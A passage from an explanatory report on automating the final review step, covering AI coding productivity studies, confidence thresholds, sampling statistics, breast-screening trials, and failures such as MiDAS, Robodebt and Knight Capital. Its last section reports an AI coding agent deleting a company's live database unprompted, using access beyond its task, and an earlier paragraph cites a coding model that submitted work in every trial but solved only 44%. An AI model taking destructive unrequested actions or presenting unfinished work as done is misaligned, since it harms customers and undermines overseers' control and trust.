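The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes influences that affected everyone, such as holidays or pressure from the new target. But developers chose when to start, so the researchers are more confident that AI raised output than about how much. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at the level of AI use in April 2026, which is smaller than the raw increase.

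| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Since a smaller share received human review, the number each reviewer looked at probably rose by closer to 60%.

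Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this pattern from people with too much to review, though a silent approval could follow a careful reading.

Review also slowed for the pull requests that still received written comments. Before the surge, 90% of these went from first edit to completion within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more work bypassed careful human review.

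The available measures of quality barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging AI-written code, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount, so they may just have been busier.

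These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and offer some support for the view that much routine review catches little. They don't show that the company could safely drop those reviews. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. The data also lacks records of outages and customer-reported defects.

### More code than finished software

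The same company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

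Demirer and colleagues attribute this shrinking gain to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and later human effort is 0.25. A value that far below 1 means extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it, so even unlimited code would produce only a limited amount of finished software.

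Review is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Developers with all three tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code but touched only 3.9 times as many files and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. The biggest drop, from lines to files, therefore comes before review and may partly reflect longer code that does no more than before. The researchers also found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied but no increase in the use of new apps in the first three months, so some of the extra software may not have been worth finishing.

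Other evidence on reviewers' workload is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, 77.8% of whom said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. At these organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active developers may account for it.

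AI-written code does not always take longer to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from each of the five agents it examined were merged faster, on average, than those written by people, perhaps because the agents got narrower tasks. In a fairer comparison, though at only one company, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer.

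Companies can also use AI to review work, but people then have to check the AI's comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers about using AI in code review. When an AI posted comments on a pull request they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. The study found no sign that AI review had solved the problem of review volume, but could not rule out that it helps, because teams with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt it.

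### The work of validating an automated step

Organisations that want software to complete the final step without a reviewer must first find out what the people at both ends need, and then test more than the AI model. Before anyone could test a transfer over the hospital link described earlier, Gottumukkala assembled a panel of the people involved to rank their priorities, interviewed specialists, and worked with administrators, IT staff and experts from the software vendors.

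Testers then send known records through the interface and compare each field received with the one sent. They should include awkward cases, such as two patients with the same name, an empty allergy list, or a message that the software sends twice because the receiving system was briefly offline. They also need to confirm that staff receive an alert when a transfer fails, because otherwise staff could mistake a missing record for a patient with nothing to report.

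Units and codes need their own tests, because two systems may represent the same fact differently. A glucose reading of 5.6 mmol/L is normal and equals about 101 mg/dL. If the interface passes on "5.6" without converting it, a system that uses mg/dL will show an impossibly low value. A range check would stop that error, but it would not stop an interface from translating the code for "twice daily" into the code for "every two days", since both are valid instructions. Someone who knows the subject has to check the translation table line by line.

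A model update can break a working connection between the model and the software that uses its output. Suppose a new version of the extraction model returns a fee as 0.015 instead of 1.5%. Ahuja's accuracy test, which ignored differences in how a percentage was written, would presumably accept either. But an accounting system that expects a percentage would read 0.015 as 0.015% and charge investors a hundredth of the correct amount. Testers therefore need to trace the value through to the finished calculation.

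*Change control* is the procedure for catching such problems. Staff record the version in use, run a fixed set of tests on the new one, have a named person approve it, and keep the old version ready in case they need it. They should do the same when somebody changes the AI's instructions, the layout of the source documents or the receiving system. Staff may have to repeat these tests often. During the period that He and colleagues studied, three new frontier models came out between September 2025 and February 2026.

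After release, staff monitor the software for failures that the tests missed. They can track how many records arrive, how many the receiving system rejects and how many the software holds back for a person, since a sudden change in any of these can indicate a fault. They also need to check a sample of outputs against the source, because a log can show that the software finished every job even when some of the results are wrong. Jarmak reports tests of four coding models. One submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

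How people use the tool can also cause problems. The team preparing the scribe trial in Wisconsin had to redesign the note template and train users before accuracy returned to its earlier level.

Some software functions need more testing than others. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in 2025, covers software that medical device makers use in production and quality control. Under the guidance, makers identify what each function is for, consider whether its failure could endanger patients, and choose tests to match. High-risk functions need more rigorous testing, often with written steps and expected results, while testers can explore the others more informally. The guidance does not cover a clinic's AI scribe, and European rules for medicine makers have their own validation requirements, but any organisation could use the same method to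 decide where to focus its testing.

Whether removing the reviewer saves work depends largely on volume. Suppose the first validation takes 400 hours, each of four yearly updates takes 50, and a monthly audit of 300 outputs takes 25, at five minutes per output. The first-year total is 900 hours, enough time for a person to review 10,800 outputs. An organisation with 2,000 outputs a year would spend about 167 hours reviewing all of them and should keep its reviewer. One with a million would need more than 83,000 hours, so it has a strong reason to automate, provided that the errors a reviewer would have caught don't do more harm than the saved time is worth.

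## Whether a system can tell which outputs need a person

Selective release depends on identifying which outputs are likely to be wrong before anyone reads them. Laboratories do this with fixed rules about which results look normal. AI systems usually rely on a score from either the model that produced the output or another model that checks it.

### Setting a threshold

An organisation that wants to release outputs by score would normally go through these steps:

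1. The software gives each output a score, such as a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Staff check a pilot sample against the source and record which outputs are wrong.
3. They set the threshold as low as they can while keeping the error rate among outputs above it within a chosen limit.
4. In daily use, the software releases outputs that score above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.
5. Staff keep checking a random sample of the released outputs.

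A lower threshold releases more outputs but usually lets through more errors. Suppose a pilot of 1,000 extracted fields contains 50 errors, spread as follows:

| Confidence | Fields | Wrong | Share released if this is the lowest band released | Error rate among released fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 70% | 1.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 150 | 12 | 85% | 2.4% |
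| Below 0.80 | 150 | 30 | 100% | 5.0% |

With a limit of 1%, the organisation would set the threshold at 0.95 and have a person review the other half. If that person catches 60% of errors, about 21 errors remain in the whole batch. Reviewing all 1,000 fields at the same catch rate would leave 20, so using the threshold halves the review work and leaves about one more error.

If the score were unrelated to accuracy, every band would have an error rate of about 5%, and no threshold would meet the limit. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is a common measure of how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Even when the AUC is high, a few wrong outputs can have very high scores, and the software would release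 them.

### Confidence scores on financial documents

In July 2026, Ahuja published a test of whether language models' stated confidence is good enough for this purpose. Besides extracting fields from fund documents, the models had to:

- check names against a reference list
- reconcile account balances
- classify clients under European financial rules
- summarise company filings
- compare several filings

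Four models did all six tasks in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the cited set-up, it also had to quote its source, state its confidence in each item and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The self-checked set-up added another pass, in which the model compared its output with the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up three times and scored 5,093 items in total.

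Of the 72 combinations, 57 met a demonstration standard, which required a single run on a single case with every item right. Only 32 met a production standard, which required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, identical answers on repeated runs, genuine source passages for at least 95% of citations, and an AUC of at least 0.70, wherever these tests applied.

Of the 25 combinations that met only the demonstration standard, 22 fell short on accuracy and 15 fell short on confidence. Three failed only because their answers changed between runs, which cannot be seen in a single demonstration.

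Field extraction was 100% accurate in every set-up, but reconciliation was about 80% accurate. One model got 32% of reconciliation items right. It did about as well as chance at saying whether an account balanced, and worse at giving the size of the discrepancy. For summaries, the average AUC was 0.52, so stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which claims to check.

Ahuja then estimated how much a person would have to review to keep errors at or below 1% of items. Ahuja chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

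| Set-up | Share a person must review | Combinations within the error limit | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cited, with confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checked | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

According to the paper's abstract, only the self-checked set-up failed to hold the error limit. But the paper's counts show that the self-checked set-up failed in four combinations and the cited set-up failed in three. The abstract may be describing an average over all combinations, which could be consistent with these counts. Either way, one extra failure in 20 is very weak evidence that self-checking is less safe.

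The 44% figure also looks too favourable. Ahuja calculated the least review each set-up would have needed if the reviewer had chosen the threshold already knowing where the errors were. For the self-checked set-up, that supposed minimum was 47%. A threshold chosen in advance could require less review only if it released too many errors or the test cases happened to be easier.

The plain set-up's perfect record means little, since a person reviewed everything. About 4% of its items were wrong, so the calculation holds only if reviewers correct every error they see. In the cited set-up, about 5.2% of items were wrong. If 1% of items were wrong and escaped review, and the reviewer caught 60% of the other errors, about 2.7% of items would still be wrong.

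This is a small study by a single author, who also set the standards. Four of the six tasks used computer-generated documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so accuracy on real paperwork would probably be lower. The generated documents allowed exact answer keys, but one key was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and another looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja's automated checks missed the mistake, which was found only because the result looked implausible. An organisation that sets a threshold using its own staff's answers runs the same risk.

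### Checking data from phone calls

An organisation can have software check a model's output again instead of asking the model how confident it is. Infinitus, an American company, uses AI to phone insurers and ask about patients' cover. Human reviewers then verify details that the software often gets wrong. In *Auto Review*, Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues (2025) describe the company's attempt to automate part of that review, which they tested on 2,260 calls from July 2024.

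The study compared a lenient check with a strict one. In the lenient check, a model read the transcript and the recorded value and judged whether the value was right. In the strict check, a model extracted the value from the transcript without seeing the recorded one, and the software approved the recorded value only if the two matched. The table gives results for the lenient check that had the highest combined score and for the strict check run on transcripts that software had corrected. The shares of values approved are estimates based on the published figures, and they assume that the test calls had the same initial error rates as the full set.

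| Field | Wrong before the check | Lenient: share approved | Lenient: wrong among approved | Strict: share approved | Strict: wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance agent's name | 10.8% | 97% | 8.1% | 44% | 2.2% |
| Call reference number | 12.9% | 92% | 6.1% | 32% | 2.1% |
| Patient's group number | 9.8% | 94% | 4.4% | 39% | 0.8% |

The lenient check would eliminate nearly all the human work but hold back only about a quarter of the wrong names. The strict check would hold back about nine in ten wrong names but send more than half of the names to a person. These checks used different models, but the trade-off was the same when Google's Gemini 1.5 did both.

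The lenient check scores best on F1, a standard measure that weights avoiding wrong approvals and approving correct values equally. F1 is a poor guide when a wrong group number could delay a patient's treatment and a needless review takes only a minute or two. Qamar and colleagues suggest strict checks for critical fields and lenient ones elsewhere.

The strict check works much like double entry, but its two extractions are not fully independent. If the speech recognition software drops a digit, both may contain the same wrong number. The authors all worked for Infinitus, and the models are now old. The authors say the company's full system makes approvals more accurate by adding human involvement and comparisons between fields, but they give no figures for it.

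Software can also choose which part of a long output a person should correct. *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets* (Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used 44 recordings of earnings calls. A language model picked sentences likely to contain misspelt names, about 5% of a call. It then received the correct versions and applied the corrections throughout the transcript.

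The F1 score for names of people, organisations and places rose from 87.5% to 92.4%, while the share of words transcribed wrongly fell only from 11.05% to 10.92%. If a difficult name did not appear in the chosen sentences, the model was unlikely to correct it anywhere. The researchers took the corrections from an existing accurate transcript, so the test doesn't include mistakes that a human corrector would make.

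### What a clean sample proves

Whatever produces the score, staff have to check a sample before they trust the threshold. About 300 randomly chosen outputs with no errors are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are wrong. That number comes from the chance that *n* outputs are all correct when the true error rate is *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If staff check a random sample of 300 outputs and find no errors, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. They can't claim a much lower rate, because a sample of 300 would still contain no errors 22% of the time at an error rate of 0.5%.

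The required sample grows quickly as the claim becomes stricter, and each error found makes it larger.

| Claim about the error rate, at 95% confidence | Sample needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

These figures assume that the people checking the sample notice every error. If they catch only 60%, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, rather than 1%. This limit also applies only to the average across all outputs. If 15 of the 300 outputs came from handwritten forms, the sample shows only that the error rate for handwritten forms is below about 18%.

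Trying many thresholds on the same sample creates another problem, because one may look safe by luck. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a procedure that accounts for this. In its set-up, one AI model answers a question and another scores the answer and suggests improvements, for up to ten rounds. A release rule specifies the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed.

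Experts judge a sample of the answers that reach the required score. For each rule, the procedure calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. This is the same calculation as for the clean sample of 300, extended to samples with errors. The procedure requires stronger evidence when it tests more rules. It uses the passing rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, every question goes to an expert.

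Cho and Sun tested the procedure on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. They allowed at most 5% of released answers to be wrong and required 90% confidence. The system released an average of 2.5% of answers with 1,000 expert judgements and 24.2% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The researchers ran the procedure 30 times at each sample size. With 1,000 judgements, the procedure approved a rule in only three runs, and with 5,000 it approved the same rule, which released 25% of answers, in 29. The AI did not improve between these tests, so the extra judgements mainly provided enough evidence to use the rule.

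Simpler methods that used the checking model's scores at face value either released too many wrong answers or automated too few questions. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 77% of questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row automated only 1.3% of questions.

On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the procedure approved no rule under the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements, although the best rule had an error rate of only about 1.5% in the calibration data. Proving that a system meets a limit takes far more evidence when its error rate is close to that limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, reaching a target level of automation took 600 judgements when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 when it was one point below.

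The researchers used the benchmark's answers, with some corrections, in place of expert judgements and excluded 377 questions without a reliable answer. Real experts would have to deal with such questions and might disagree about them. Collecting the judgements could also take considerable time. If each judgement takes as long as an ordinary review, an organisation that collects 5,000 must process 20,000 further questions before it saves as much time as it spent, unless experts would have reviewed the judged answers anyway.

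### Discarding bad answers before an expert sees them

Software can also save reviewers' time by rejecting outputs that are clearly wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI-written mathematical proofs, where correct answers to hard problems are rare and experts have little time. The software may discard many bad proofs but must keep nearly all the good ones. An expert still reviews every remaining proof, so nothing takes effect without human approval.

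One system splits a proof into parts and asks a model to suggest possible errors in the whole proof and in each part. A model then judges each suggested error several times, and the system rejects the proof if the model rates any single error as serious in enough of those judgements. Checking a specific suggested error seems easier than judging a whole proof. On one set of research problems, the same model had an AUC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged suggested errors.

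Nie and colleagues compared the system with a simpler method in which a model votes 16 times on the whole proof. When each method could discard at most 5% of correct proofs, the system left experts with 46% fewer incorrect proofs to review, averaged over three problem sets. Training the model that judges suggested errors raised the reduction to 57%.

The practical benefit depends on how rare correct proofs are. If *p* is the share of proofs that are correct, *R* the share of incorrect proofs the software rejects and *F* the share of correct proofs it wrongly rejects, the average number an expert must read for each correct proof is:

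1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

On a set of university competition problems, voting rejected 38.4% of incorrect proofs and the new system rejected 70.4%. If one proof in 20 were correct and each method rejected 5% of the correct ones, an expert would read about 13 proofs for each correct one with voting and about seven with the new system.

The test sets were small. One had only 35 correct proofs, so a 5% limit on wrong rejections allowed just one. The main results are also optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. When they repeated the competition test with a threshold chosen on separate proofs, the system rejected 45 of 58 incorrect proofs and two of 50 correct ones. The experiments covered only mathematics. An invoice or a clinical note may contain a plausible false fact without any flaw in its reasoning, and this kind of check might miss it.

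### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening tested the use of an AI score to decide how much human attention a case gets. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

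About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That implies about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports an actual reduction of 44.2%. It also found that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no significant increase in false alarms.

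Nobody can count the missed cancers on the day of screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at interval cancers in the trial's latest analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. They define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one.

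HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers versus 93. The result met the trial's test of non-inferiority, meaning AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

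ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that it was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new arrangement did not miss many more cancers, and only weak evidence that it missed fewer.

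MASAI supports varying the amount of human review according to a score, but it doesn't show whether results could safely be released on the score alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The software's marks may also have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as a replacement for human readers. The systematic review reports that one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results were non-inferior to two radiologists. These figures cover cancer detection but not interval cancers, which MASAI examined in its longer follow-up.

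### When the inputs or the model change

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the answering model, the checking model and the release rule stay fixed, and new questions come from the same mix as the pilot. If any of these changes, the system may still meet the limit, but the pilot sample is no longer evidence that it does.

The error rate can rise without any change to the software if the mix of documents changes. Suppose 0.5% of released outputs from typed contracts are wrong, and 3% of those from scanned contracts. If 90% of contracts are typed, the overall error rate is 0.75%, which is within a limit of 1%. If the organisation then takes on a client who sends scans, and half of all contracts are now scanned, the rate rises to 1.75%.

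A new model can change what a confidence score means. If the old model gave 0.85 to answers that its replacement rates at 0.95, a threshold of 0.9 will release outputs that used to go to a person. Even if the new model is more accurate overall, its released outputs may exceed the error limit because more of its errors have high scores. Staff therefore need to check a fresh sample of its outputs, and perhaps set a new threshold, before they let it release anything.

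Published results go out of date for the same reasons. Infinitus tested its checks on calls made only a week after the last calls it used for training, so the results are weak evidence of how the checks would perform once insurers changed their plans or number formats. MASAI's results may not hold for a screening programme with different software or a different population of women.

Continued sampling can reveal large changes but is poor at detecting small ones. If staff check 300 released outputs a month and the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 3%, they should expect to find about nine errors instead of one or two. If it only doubles to 1%, they should expect about three, which could easily happen by chance even if the rate hadn't changed.

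## What happens when an automated final step goes wrong

Checking a sample of outputs reveals a fault only after some wrong ones have taken effect. The damage depends on how fast the software releases them and how soon somebody stops it.

Unlike a clerk's slip, a software fault repeats in every case that meets the same conditions, as fast as the software runs. It can also go unnoticed for a long time because nobody handles the individual items.

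### Estimating the loss

A simple estimate of the damage is:

loss = wrong releases per hour × hours until detection × loss per wrong release − amount reversed

Suppose software sends 500 payments an hour and a faulty update makes 2% of them, or ten an hour, $40 too high. If nobody notices for 72 hours, the firm overpays $28,800, and if it recovers half of that, it loses $14,400. Finding the fault within an hour would have limited the overpayment to $400. A clerk who enters 30 payments an hour at the single-entry error rate of 0.29% would make about six errors in 72 hours of work, compared with the software's 720.

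The estimate is too low if people detect the fault but let the software keep running, so it should cover the time until somebody stops the software. It also leaves out harm that can't be measured in money.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud, decide cases and collect money. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a person's claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the system recorded intentional fraud by default. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was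 unintentional.

MiDAS followed fixed "logic trees" rather than using AI, and it had no way to establish what a claimant had intended. The agency demanded that one plaintiff repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of $28,380.

The often-quoted 93% error rate for the system appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and covers only some of the cases. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) covers a different group, which the agency had pulled back from appeal hearings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count.

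| Review | Fraud findings covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7,328 cases withdrawn from appeal hearings | 8% affirmed |
| 2016 | Some of the automated findings | 93% wrong |
| August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer alone | 85% reversed |
| August 2017 | 22,589 that the computer started and an investigator also handled | 44% reversed |

The two groups in the August 2017 review total about 44,000 reversals out of 62,784 findings, or 70%. They exclude 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the claimant owed nothing.

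Findings that involved an investigator were therefore about half as likely to be wrong, but investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not choose cases for investigation at random. Its grouping of the cases may also have changed. An interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), had put more than 20,000 cases in the automated group and roughly 28,000 in the group with staff involvement.

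Staff involvement could be slight. According to the court, any staff edit to the file counted as involvement, and staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. In one case, an examiner opened the plaintiff's file, and more than a year later MiDAS recorded fraud because the plaintiff had not answered the questionnaire.

The interim report also explains why so many findings with staff involvement were wrong. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging rule. An investigator who applied it correctly would have confirmed a wrong finding, so preventing these errors required changing the rule.

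In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. A phone call before the decision might have prevented those mistakes. The agency had time to make such calls, since the computer-only findings averaged about 60 a day.

CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have examiners review the software's recommendations. But under its proposal, only examiners who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also recommended spreading wages over time and wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. Human review under these conditions would probably have caught fewer errors than the term suggests.

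The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) describes a further $20 million settlement that people had waited nearly nine years for. By the time the agency corrected its findings, it had taken tax refunds and wages, and some claimants had filed for bankruptcy.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same kind of mistake about income on a larger scale. Welfare recipients had to report what they earned each fortnight. According to Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the figures did not match, it automatically raised a debt.

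Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would treat 13 truthful reports of no income as false.

The process lacked a human check of what the person had earned in each fortnight, for example from payslips, before money was demanded. In the preface to the final report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". BTW Media describes the design as "burden shifting", because recipients could face a precise-looking demand with little evidence behind it.

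Without that check, the scheme could grow quickly. LSJ, a law journal, reports that it went from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. If an officer needed half an hour to establish the facts of each case, 20,000 cases a week would occupy about 270 full-time staff. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human check is only part of the remedy, because an officer who checked the division and the comparison would have found nothing wrong with either. BTW Media also notes that averaging continued in later versions of the scheme, even though they involved more staff.

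Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says outside tribunals struck down the use of averaging in many decisions. Each decision could help the person who appealed, but the government left the rule in place for everyone else.

The Robodebt scheme ran for years after its faults were public. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, it faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging. Cancelling the debts did not undo their other effects. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

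### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server while installing software (*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the market had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.

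In July 2012 a technician began installing new code to replace an old function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The technician did not copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders that the market had already completed. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

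That is almost 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review. Someone who read a few might have noticed nothing unusual, since they averaged only about 100 shares each. But the installation happened only once on each of the eight servers, so someone could have checked them all. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of this kind could have prevented the event. Nothing was wrong with the customers' orders or with Knight's plan for handling them.

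People had other chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

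Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run the old function too.

The loss averaged only about $115 per trade, but it totaled roughly $10 million a minute. If it grew evenly, stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million.

### When the transfer is at fault

A transfer can fail even if the sending and receiving systems both work correctly. Suppose a laboratory sends patient numbers and test results as two separate columns, and one column slips down by a row. Every patient then receives somebody else's result. The number of records is still right, and each result is plausible, so neither a count nor a range check would find the fault. The laboratory could prevent it by sending each result in the same message as the patient's number and date of birth, if the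 receiving system rejected any message where those details didn't match the chart.

According to earlier research cited by Gottumukkala, mismatched patient records are one of the barriers to exchanging health information electronically. This shows that the problem is familiar, but not how often it harms anyone. Wrong units, as in the earlier example of an unconverted glucose reading, are a similar danger.

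Knight's order router is a well-documented example of a missing transfer of information. The router and another part of Knight's system both held data about the same customer orders. The other part detected that the market had filled those orders but did not send this information to the router, which needed it to stop the trading.

Knight had also sent the wrong data into a live system the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its checklist for such exercises and changed the controls on that system, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

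A transfer fault may also have contributed to Michigan's false accusations. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* that suggest a major problem with importing data into MiDAS. The system often accused people without all the information it needed. The evidence for the transfer fault is weaker than for the wage-averaging fault, which the agency itself counted. If the records are right, a reviewer looking only at MiDAS would have seen the same incomplete file.

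### AI agents with access to live systems

AI agents add a different risk, because they can choose actions nobody specified in advance. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The company's founder said customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

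*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), an account from Railway, the company that hosted the data, describes an agent that deleted a database without being told to. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a step towards fixing it. It had access to far more than the task required. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but the route the agent used had no delay and no undo.

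Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* says PocketOS had restored a partial backup but still had large gaps. Railway later said that it had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back. The early reports probably describe what PocketOS could restore on its own. Even a full recovery came too late to help rental firms whose customers had already arrived.

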